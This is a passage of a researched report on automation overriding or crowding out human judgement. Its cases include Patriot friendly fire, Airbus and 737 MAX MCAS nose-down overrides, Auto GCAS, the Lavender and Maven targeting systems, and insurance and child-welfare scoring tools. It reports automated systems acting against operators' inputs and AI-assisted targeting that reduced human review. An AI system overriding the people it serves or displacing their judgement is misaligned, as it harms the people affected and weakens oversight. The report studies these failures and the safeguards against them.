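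In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned the Army about using Patriot in automatic mode. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a version of that work published after the accidents, describes how unquestioning belief in a system can lead operators to omit sensible checks. Hawley had a stake in being proved right, but a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened.

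His account of the automatic mode's origins explains why the warning was needed. A contractor's engineer told him that its engagement rules had been adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There was little else at that altitude to hit by mistake, and commanders in a nuclear war would have tolerated a high risk of error. Patriot's designers kept the older system's authority even though the conditions that made it reasonable no longer applied in the lower and far busier airspace where Patriot worked.

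After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire on their own initiative, even in self-defence. This prevented another mistake but left too little time to stop most ballistic missiles, and Hawley thought it lucky that no more missiles arrived. The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but it did not lengthen training much. Hawley wrote in 2017 that operators still made similar errors in tests when they met situations they had not practised.

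The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, but it also blamed unreliable IFF and poor sharing of information between air defence systems. An extra minute to decide would have helped a crew little if it had no new information, so it is hard to say whether a more sceptical crew would have prevented either accident.

People also make such mistakes without an automated classifier. Mary Cummings's essay *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) describes how two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq in 1994 mistook US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and killed all 26 people on board. One controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but another on the same aircraft, who was speaking to the F-15 pilots, did not know. In a third friendly-fire incident in the 2003 war, a US pilot attacked a Patriot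 battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and missed the other. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the Navy's investigation found that the commanding officer had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the ship had problems with its identification friend or foe (IFF) system and its data link, and that the people on watch did not clearly understand which identification functions were working.

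These were much the same weaknesses the Defense Science Board had identified 20 years earlier. But the reported findings do not establish that the ship's computer decided what to attack. The case looks more like that of the Vincennes, whose crew misunderstood the situation and made a fatal decision themselves.

### When the aircraft pushed the nose down

In civil aviation, override usually comes from software meant to prevent a stall. A wing stalls and loses much of its lift when it meets the air at too steep an angle. Sensors on the fuselage measure this angle, called the angle of attack. If the reading is too high, the software lowers the nose, and on many Airbus aircraft the pilot cannot raise it past the limit. This protects pilots from their own mistakes but can endanger them when the sensors are wrong.

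On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of the Airbus A330's three air-data units began sending intermittent false readings, some showing an angle of attack of about 50 degrees. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reconstructed the sequence in its 2011 final report.

The flight computers had a filter for such errors. When a reading jumped away from the others, they ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another false spike was present as that period ended, it could get through the filter. This happened twice, and the computers reacted as though the aircraft was close to a stall and moved the elevators to push the nose down.

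The captain, who was flying by hand because the autopilot had disconnected, pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond at first. The computers' command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. The aircraft dropped 650 feet before he recovered it, and it dropped another 400 feet less than three minutes later. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

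The crew had no simple, labelled switch for turning off this protection and did not know that false angle-of-attack data had triggered it. They landed safely at Learmonth. Airbus then gave crews a procedure for switching off a faulty air-data unit and changed the algorithm so that this pattern of spikes could no longer reach the controls. The investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million A330 and A340 flight hours in which the flaw had made the aircraft pitch down.

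On 5 November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321, froze in position as it climbed out of Bilbao. According to Germany's federal air accident investigators, the aircraft's computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, because the two frozen sensors agreed with each other. Their fixed reading had been harmless at lower altitude, but it began to indicate a risk of stalling as the aircraft climbed and gained speed, because the angle at which the aircraft could stall became smaller.

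Near 31,000 feet the computers lowered the nose, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute. The pilots stopped the descent after losing about 4,000 feet by pulling back on the sidestick, but this did not end the override, and they had to keep pulling to stay level. After exchanging messages with Lufthansa's engineers, they switched off one of the air-data units. The computers then had too few agreeing data sources and turned off the protection. The crew landed in Munich without injuries.

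European regulators quickly required an emergency procedure in which pilots switch off two of the three air-data units if the nose keeps going down even when they pull back on the sidestick. The procedure restores control by depriving the computer of information, which is counterintuitive enough that a crew who did not know it might struggle to invent it. The regulators later required airlines to replace some types of sensor.

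A newer Airbus case shows why investigators need to distinguish an override from a fault. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down, and several people were hurt. A month later, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer, and airlines had to change the software or hardware on thousands of aircraft. The European regulator reported that the autopilot had stayed on and that the aircraft had lost only a limited amount of height. On that evidence, a computer had malfunctioned, rather than a protective rule overriding the pilots.

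### MCAS and its redesign

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. It added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle more like earlier 737s. When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

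Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, an automatic trim function, used only one sensor at a time, and on this flight it used the faulty one. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and each time the captain raised it with the electric trim switches on his control column. He did this more than 20 times, but MCAS could start again five seconds after he released the switches. He then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed the nose up less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

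Two cockpit switches could have stopped the stabiliser from moving electrically, but the crew did not use them. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. Pulling back on the column, which stops some automatic trim on a 737, did not stop MCAS. Indonesia's investigators also found that Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would recognise and correct such a failure did not hold in a cockpit full of other warnings.

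The same aircraft had suffered the same fault on the previous night's flight. With an extra pilot in the cockpit, that crew used the cut-out switches and reached Jakarta. The fault was therefore survivable, but this does not show that an ordinary crew of two should have been expected to work out what to do in time.

The second crash is harder to blame on pilots not knowing about the switches, because Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had told crews to use them after the Lion Air crash. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor's reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to about 75 degrees soon after take-off. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the crew switched off the electric trim. They then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, but at high speed the air pressed on the stabiliser so strongly that they could not turn the wheel. They turned the electric trim back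 on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

Ethiopian investigators concentrated on MCAS in their final report of 2022. American investigators agreed that MCAS had caused the nose-down commands, but objected that the report paid too little attention to the crew, who had left the engines at take-off power. They also disagreed about why the sensor had failed, and thought a bird had hit it. These disagreements do not change whether the machine overrode the pilots, but they affect any judgement of how much difference better training might have made.

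The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in the United States in November 2020, with MCAS limited in several ways:

| | MCAS at the time of the crashes | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Used one angle-of-attack sensor | Compares two, and shuts off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | Could keep acting after the pilot corrected it | Acts once each time the aircraft enters a high angle of attack |
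| Strength | Could move the stabiliser so far that the pilots could not hold the nose up | Cannot move it further than a pilot can counter by pulling the column |

Boeing also revised the manuals, and the FAA required simulator training. The limit on strength is the most important change for the question of control, because it still protects the pilot if both sensors are wrong in the same way, as they were on the Lufthansa flight. A pilot who doesn't know the cause can still respond naturally by pulling back.

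Barshi describes a type of automation that Sidney Dekker and David Woods call "strong, silent, and wrong". He thought that since designers cannot prevent every error, they should at least make the automation show what it is doing. More information would probably have helped the Lion Air pilots. The Ethiopian crew knew enough to use the switches but still could not move the stabiliser by hand, so reducing the automation's strength also mattered in that aircraft.

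### An override that saves pilots

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a good example of a machine override that can benefit the pilot. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on a target or unconscious after a tight turn. A warning does not help an unconscious pilot. In 2014 the Air Force began installing Auto GCAS on F-16s so that the aircraft could recover without the pilot's help.

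The computer continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If it calculates that the aircraft will hit the ground without an immediate pull-up, it rolls the wings level and climbs at about five times the force of gravity. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the computer returns control to the pilot. The pilot can also cancel the manoeuvre with a switch on the control stick.

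The system's developers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. Putting collisions first would mean pulling up early to leave a margin for error, but pilots fly low on purpose and would soon distrust or switch off a system that interrupted them. The system therefore waits until the last moment, by which time a capable pilot would normally have acted. If it has to act, the pilot has probably missed the danger or can't respond to it.

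In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor, in another aircraft, shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the F-16 out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness and flew home. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving about a dozen F-16s and their pilots.

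A count of the pilots saved by an automatic pull-up system depends on judging what would have happened without it. This is easy when the pilot was unconscious, but a distracted pilot might have looked up half a second later. A complete assessment would also include the times when the system pulled up unnecessarily or failed to pull up when it should have. Even if a few of the credited rescues were doubtful, the system would still have saved the other pilots by taking control from them.

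Both Auto GCAS and the original MCAS could move an aircraft against the pilot's current command. Auto GCAS acts briefly, when the options for avoiding the ground have almost run out, and then stops. MCAS could act repeatedly on a single bad sensor reading while the pilots were awake and trying to correct it. We therefore learn much more about such a system from the conditions in which it overrides the pilot than from the fact that it can.

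### What investigators do not see

Accident investigators can often establish the sequence of events to a fraction of a second, because flight recorders store each sensor's readings, the computer's commands and the pilot's control inputs. They can therefore show that MCAS moved the stabiliser against the Lion Air captain's inputs. It is harder for them to show that automation displaced a person's judgement. No recorder can capture whether the Patriot crew in Kuwait doubted the symbol on their screen, and what the crew learned afterwards could have influenced their own accounts.

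Investigators may also stop before they reach the most important causes. Ding (2024) argues that military boards of inquiry tend to avoid examining how a system was designed, because the serving officers on them do not want to implicate the senior officials who bought it. He cites a study of military aviation accidents which found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related decisions were made at the concept stage. If he is right, military reports will attribute too many accidents to mistakes by operators rather than designers. The British inquiry into the Tornado was a partial exception, since it criticised the criteria in Patriot's software, but Patriot was another country's weapon.

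Hawley told Ding about an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect could change the settings by landing on it. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money. If a soldier had later selected the wrong setting, an investigation board might easily have called it operator error.

Accident reports are least useful for working out whether override does more good than harm. Suppose a stall-protection function acts correctly on 1,000 flights, and one in 50 of those flights would otherwise have crashed. The function has prevented 20 crashes, but those flights land normally, so nobody investigates them. If it also acts wrongly twice and one of those aircraft crashes, the accident files will include the crash it caused but none of the 20 it prevented.

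Near misses can be overlooked in the same way. Hawley heard stories of Patriot units almost attacking friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, but the Army left that war more confident in the automatic mode. The first MCAS failure, which a Lion Air crew survived, became important evidence only because the next crew died. To estimate how often override helps, researchers would need recorder data from ordinary flights, including every flight that landed safely after the computer and the pilot disagreed.

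## Records of decision systems in use

Accident files leave out the decisions that ended well. Offices that consult a computer every day record those too, and their records can show how often staff follow the computer's recommendations and sometimes whether they should have. A person formally makes every decision in these offices, so the main concern is that the computer crowds out human judgement. Some civilian agencies have opened their records to researchers. Armed forces rarely open theirs, and most accounts of AI in targeting come from anonymous sources.

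### Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) describes an AI system that the Israeli army reportedly used to pick out people to attack in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Its sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such systems during the war.

They said the software rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and looked for those characteristics in everyone else. Officers set the rating above which a person became a potential target. Police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives could score highly because they communicated in similar ways to militants.

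About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the system's selections by hand and found that 90 per cent had links to Hamas. The army then told officers to treat a selection almost as an order, without examining the intelligence behind it. Before approving an attack on a suspected junior militant, they only had to confirm that the target was a man. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human".

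More time on that check would hardly have helped. B. said most of the system's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. An officer who listened for a male voice would have heard one and approved the attack.

The officers also said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. One officer could approve them all in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. Spending half an hour on each would take 18,500 hours, or about a month for 50 analysts on 12-hour shifts. If these figures are roughly right, the longer reviews were possible but would have slowed the bombing. One of Abraham's sources defended the short reviews, saying that a junior militant did not justify the manpower.

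The Israel Defense Forces disputed this account in an official reply to the Guardian, denying that it used AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person was one. It described the supposed system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

The directives may well have required this even if, in practice, officers spent 20 seconds on a target. The denial that the military used AI to predict who was a militant is harder to accept. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites a presentation from February 2023 in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". He said the military had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

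That presentation is good evidence that such a tool existed, but not of how officers used it in late 2023. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used its digital tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* similarly notes that outsiders can't fully check the reporting on Lavender without access to the systems. The accounts of the 20-second review and the single check therefore rest on anonymous testimony.

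If the testimony is accurate, Lavender is a clear case of automation crowding out human judgement. The officers stopped checking because their commanders told them to, not because they had come to trust the computer too much, so automation bias is not the best explanation.

People also made some of the most important choices. B. said superiors shouted for more targets, and that on days when the system had too few, the army lowered the rating it required. The hand-checked sample could not show how accurate the system would be at a lower rating. Two sources said the army allowed the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Another said he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The IDF says it assesses expected civilian harm separately for each target.

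Abraham attributes thousands of deaths to "the AI program's decisions", which gives the software too much of the responsibility, because people set the number of civilians who could be killed. An officer who added 1,200 names because the pace of bombing had dropped also resembles Burridge's bully, although the pressure on him came from his superiors.

B. trusted the machine more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and said that it "did it coldly. And that made it easier." Relying on a computer that feels no grief may restrain a vengeful soldier, but an officer who finds killing easier because a machine chose the victim is describing what Cummings called a moral buffer.

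### The school in Minab

The United States has said more about its own targeting software, but it has not released its investigation of the worst known mistake in its war with Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American strike hit a primary school in Minab, southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

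The US military was using the Maven Smart System, made by the data analytics company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the system publicly at a Palantir conference in March. Maven combined data from radar, satellites, drones and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed how to attack.

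Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. Such a draft could save a lawyer time, but if it draws on the same faulty record as the target recommendation, it gives the lawyer no independent check on that recommendation.

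US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Each approval may have taken longer than that, since ten teams working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes per target, and planners had probably chosen many of the targets long before the war.

The Minab school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. A wall separated it from the compound by 2016, and it had its own website. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises a reconstruction by Bloomberg, which relied on officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. They said an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but had recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The database still listed the site as military.

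Anonymous sources disagree about how much AI contributed to the strike. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the people who had compiled the target list over many years. They thought AI might have caught the error, because a simple internet search would have turned up the school. Bloomberg's sources agreed that the intelligence was out of date, but said investigators had also found that over-reliance on AI contributed.

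Both accounts could be true. A person may have created the error, and software may then have carried it through the process so quickly that nobody looked at the site again. Whether Maven displaced human judgement depends on whether reviewers would have approved the same target from the same database without it. They might have, since American planners relied on outdated information about Belgrade when they bombed the Chinese embassy there in 1999, long before such software.

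According to Albergotti's sources, human reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last day or two before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have requested a software comparison of old and new satellite images. His sources did not know whether anyone had done so. A log of which images the reviewers opened, and for how long, would be much more informative than a record that they approved the target.

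Military Times, citing Defense Department data, reports that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. This known weakness may not have made analysts more cautious. It gives them good reason to check a truck that Maven has just found in a drone video, but less reason to doubt a building that their own colleagues listed as a military site years ago.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US forces in the region, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. His statement answers the fear that automation will override people, but not the concern that it will crowd out their judgement. By mid-October 2026 the Pentagon had still not published its report, and an official told reporters that the investigation was continuing.

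### Pressure to match a forecast

American health insurance provides a civilian example of how an employer can discourage staff from disagreeing with an automated tool. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used a tool called nH Predict to forecast how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the public insurance for older Americans.

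In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, that naviHealth had set its staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 3 per cent of the forecast length. The company later tightened the target to 1 per cent. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

Suppose that a case manager has 50 patients with an average forecast of 17 days, and that the employer applies the target to the total:

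50 × 17 = 850 days

1% of 850 = 8.5 days

If one patient needs ten extra days, the case manager misses the target unless another patient leaves early. At 3 per cent, the margin would be 25.5 days. A case manager under the tighter rule may know that a forecast is wrong and still have a strong reason to follow it.

The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined insurers' own records and reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, had refused 10.9 per cent of requests for care after hospital discharge in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. Its refusal rate for skilled nursing homes was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. These official findings are much firmer evidence than testimony, but they do not isolate the effect of nH Predict, because the company was changing other parts of its approval process in the same years.

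UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict did not make coverage decisions. It described the tool as a guide to the care a patient might need, and said that decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. That defence is incomplete, because targets like those STAT reported can let a forecast shape a decision without formally making it.

Patients' families sued in Minnesota in November 2023. They alleged that more than 90 per cent of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appealed. If 20 people out of 10,000 appeal and 18 win, we know very little about the other 9,980, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. These figures therefore can't establish that nH Predict was wrong 90 per cent of the time. The low appeal rate doesn't show that the refusals were correct either, because sick people may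 lack the strength or money to appeal.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let the families pursue those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. He did not decide whether the tool had in effect determined anyone's coverage.

### Screeners who corrected a faulty score

Staff do not always follow a computer when they have the means to question it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate a report of neglect or abuse. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20, based on the estimated likelihood that the children would be placed outside their home or be the subject of another call.

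If the estimated risk of placement was high enough, the screen labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who wanted to close it without an investigation needed a supervisor's approval. An extra step like this should push people towards the computer's advice.

The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong information into the tool, partly because some database queries had returned zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. They excluded calls that the law required workers to investigate, calls about open cases and calls without a score, which left 11,802 calls.

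| What the worker saw | Correct score | Calls investigated |
|---|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label | All such calls | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | Too low for the label | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Higher than shown | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | As shown, or lower | around 30% |

Workers rejected the "mandatory" label in 34 per cent of the calls that carried it, and in 43 per cent of those given it by mistake. They were even better at spotting scores that were too low. When the correct score called for the label, the displayed score made little difference to how likely workers were to investigate, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

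Workers corrected excessive scores less reliably. Outside the highest range, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparably clear difference in how workers responded to overestimated and accurate scores. Workers still investigated 57 per cent of the calls wrongly labelled "mandatory". Some of those calls may have warranted investigation for reasons outside what the tool measured, so this figure does not measure deference.

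The workers took some account of the tool. Before its introduction, they investigated 58 per cent of the calls that would have qualified for the label, and afterwards 71 per cent. They still investigated about 45 per cent of all calls, so they had mainly changed which families they chose.

In this study, a "correct" score is the one the tool would have shown with the right inputs, and it could still be wrong about the family. But later decisions suggest that the workers chose well. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. The same comparison was not possible for calls that the workers closed.

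De-Arteaga and colleagues thought the workers did well partly because they could still consult the original records, which often contained information the tool had missed. The workers also heard the call and had time to check the records. The officers who described Lavender said they had no duty to examine the underlying intelligence, and their check could not detect the system's most common error. Both groups had the formal power to refuse, but only the call workers had a good way to know when to use it.

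The call workers had also learned the job before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not know whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about the second generation of operators in automated plants.

### Judges who overruled an algorithm

Human judgement may also make matters worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, examines American judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm recommended a decision based on the risk of misconduct, such as failing to appear in court, and the judges could override it.

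It is hard to tell whether a judge was right to detain someone, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. Angelova and colleagues addressed this problem by using courts' nearly random assignment of cases to judges. If two judges receive similar defendants and one releases more of them, the difference in misconduct indicates how risky the additional defendants were.

One study of judges who could overrule an algorithm found that 90 per cent of them did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. The successful judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, while the others were more likely to overreact to striking events.

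These judges were clearly still using their own judgement. Most of them would have predicted misconduct more accurately if they had deferred to the system. But a judge may properly consider more than misconduct, such as what will happen to a defendant's children if he is jailed, and overriding the system for that reason can look like a bad prediction.

The results do not contradict the Allegheny study, because the two groups had different tasks. The call workers were correcting a data error and had access to the right information. Most judges were trying to improve on a forecast of someone's future behaviour, which people generally do badly.

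Freedom to depart from advice can also lead to unequal treatment. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, which found that judges overruled low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that the workers' departures from the tool in Allegheny County made racial disparities worse.

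### Why override rates are hard to interpret

A low override rate may reflect either deference or a good system. Suppose that two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right, and that each office rejects 50:

| | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 50 | 0 | 950 |
| Office B | 5 | 45 | 860 |

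Staff in both offices follow the computer's recommendations 95 per cent of the time. Office A's staff catch half of the computer's errors, while Office B would get better results if its staff approved every recommendation. An investigator has to know which recommendations were wrong to tell the two offices apart.

Even that is not enough to establish crowding out, because a person who approves a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake alone. The investigator also needs to know what people thought before they saw the advice. In a third office, staff record their own decision on each of 1,000 cases, then see the recommendation and decide again:

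| | Staff right before the advice | Staff right after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 900 right recommendations | 750 | 890 |
| 100 wrong recommendations | 60 | 10 |
| All cases | 810 | 900 |

In this office, staff had initially judged correctly in 60 cases where the computer was wrong, but they abandoned their judgement in 50 of them. That is strong evidence of crowding out, which the final agreement rate of 98 per cent could not have shown. The advice also led staff to correct 140 mistakes, so the office became more accurate overall. Whether the advice was worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

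People may also take less care over a first judgement if they know advice is coming. An agency could avoid this by withholding the advice in a random selection of cases and comparing the results. It should not test people by showing them false scores about real children, which De-Arteaga and colleagues accept would be unethical. They could study the question in Allegheny County only because an accident had produced the false scores and the county had been open about it. Other agencies could learn from their own faults if they kept the score each worker saw.

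Rule changes can also be informative. When naviHealth reportedly tightened its target from 3 to 1 per cent, patients' medical needs presumably did not change at the same time. If their stays moved closer to the forecasts soon afterwards, and the forecasts had not improved, the target would be the most likely cause.

All these methods require finding out who was right, which may be very difficult in war. Investigators may never establish whether a man killed in a bombed house belonged to Hamas. The best substitute may be to have experienced analysts re-examine a random sample of approved targets, using the original intelligence but without seeing the system's rating. If they rejected many targets that the first reviewers had approved in seconds, the high approval rate would look much more like deference to the system than independent agreement with it.

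## Tests of design and procedural safeguards

Designers, trainers and regulators have proposed many ways to keep an operator's judgement active. Researchers have measured how some affect people's decisions, but others have only been demonstrated, recommended or required by law. Most of these safeguards address the danger that the machine will dominate. Choosing operators with combat experience, the remedy that follows from Burridge's argument, has had no comparable test.

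### Contracts with the computer

Writing for the NATO task group in 2006, Draper and colleagues recommended that operators delegate tasks to the computer under contracts that limit what it may do. Their model was Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT), which Robert Taylor had helped to develop for British fast-jet pilots before he borrowed Burridge's phrase. Taylor, Brown and Dickson, in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, explained the system to a NATO symposium in 2002. The pilot puts each task at one of six levels:

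| PACT level | What the computer does | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded | Nothing | Does the whole task |
| 1, at call | Advises if asked | Decides and acts |
| 2, advisory | Offers advice | Accepts or rejects the advice, and acts |
| 3, in support | Offers advice, and acts if authorised | Authorises or refuses |
| 4, direct support | Acts unless stopped | May revoke the action |
| Automatic | Does the whole task | Monitors, and may interrupt |

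Level 3 is management by consent, and level 4 is management by exception. A contract also specifies when a task may move to another level. In the British prototype, for example, chaff (material that confuses enemy radar) could be released automatically by default. If less than 30 per cent of the chaff remained, the task could drop to level 4, level 2 or full pilot command. Pilots could set these terms before take-off and change them in flight by voice or with switches on the stick and throttle.

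Contracts mainly help when proposals arrive too fast to check. The operator of four drones in the earlier example received 60 proposals an hour and could check 20. If he had settled 40 routine ones in advance, such as those on spacing and fuel, he could have examined the other 20. But if the contract had also covered target approvals, he would still have approved targets without checking them, only before take-off.

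The cost is that he has to remember what he agreed. Suppose that ten tasks each have a default level and two alternatives:

3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations

The operator needs to know only the level of automation for the current task, but can still get it wrong. The Patriot director who ordered launchers to ready status apparently misjudged a single mode setting. A system that changes levels by itself gives the operator more to keep track of.

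The British project also planned to change levels according to the pilot's condition, which it would estimate from brain activity, heart rate, gaze and behaviour. If a pilot could not overcome severe disorientation, the computer would move the recovery of the aircraft to level 4. Taylor and colleagues expected clear signs in that case, but only weak ones from a pilot who was disoriented without knowing it, because he would be relaxed and behave normally. An operator who approves everything without thinking might look just as normal, so this kind of monitoring would probably not detect that automation had displaced his judgement.

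The evidence for PACT consists of a demonstration to the Ministry of Defence in March 2001 and a step-by-step walkthrough of an imagined mission. These showed that the parts could work together. Taylor and colleagues did not compare pilots with and without contracts, so we don't know whether contracts help people catch a machine's mistakes.

Draper and colleagues also argued that armies have always relied on delegation. However, a human subordinate can question an order that no longer makes sense, and the same NATO group thought unmanned vehicles could not appreciate the consequences of lethal force. A contract has to state in advance much of what a good subordinate would understand without being told.

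### Calling a play

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed a related form of delegation based on a sports team's playbook. A coach can call a play without directing each player's movements because the players have all learned the same plan. Similarly, an operator might order several drones to search an area and leave the details to the computer, or specify some of them. The operator and the computer need a shared model of how the large task divides into smaller ones.

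Parasuraman and colleagues tested a simple delegation interface in *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005). Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots and tried to capture the flag of an opponent with the same number of robots. They used automated plays, set individual points for the robots to travel to, or combined the two.

In the first experiment, the interface helped participants win more often and finish sooner when they could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, participants did best when they could switch freely between plays and manual control, although they reported a slightly higher workload. The third compared eight interfaces that gave participants different amounts of flexibility. Flexible interfaces produced better results with four robots but not with eight.

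This measured benefit supports giving operators a choice over how much to delegate. The advantage disappeared with eight robots, so it may not hold when one person runs a large fleet of drones. Capturing a flag is also a poor test of judgement about the use of force, because a player could win by calling good plays quickly without having to notice that the computer had identified the wrong target.

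Another weakness of plays is that no playbook covers every situation. When no play fits, an operator may choose the nearest one anyway, or may be too out of practice to control the vehicles by hand. Miller's group later ran experiments on such situations because they suspected automation bias could be a problem.

NATO continued its work on delegation after 2006. A task group on supervising several unmanned vehicles, which reported in 2012, collected demonstrations from member countries, including an American interface built around plays. Demonstrations help engineers find practical faults, but they are weaker evidence than an experiment in which some operators work without the safeguard.

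### Showing evidence instead of instructions

Draper and colleagues wanted displays that let operators assess a situation independently and see the reasons for any automated classification. This safeguard addresses the machine's control over what the operator sees. For a suspected missile launcher, the operator might get the label, the original image, the time the drone took it and the features that led to the classification.

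Requiring software to give reasons for its answers would not be enough on its own. If the software misreads an image and bases its explanation on the same misreading, the explanation gives the operator no independent check on the answer. The Patriot crew who checked the Tornado's identification signal were in a similar position.

An experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) supports the case for giving people information before instructions. Twenty-seven pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a display that described the icing, and nine had a display that told them what to do about it. Both aids helped when they were accurate. When the aids were inaccurate, pilots who had them did worse than those with no aid, especially if the display gave commands.

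A faulty machine therefore still did some damage when it only described the problem to the pilots, but less than when it prescribed an answer. A drone display that reports "long vehicle, heat at the rear" leaves the operator more to work out than one that marks the vehicle for attack. The operator also needs more time, which may be a serious drawback when friendly troops are under fire.

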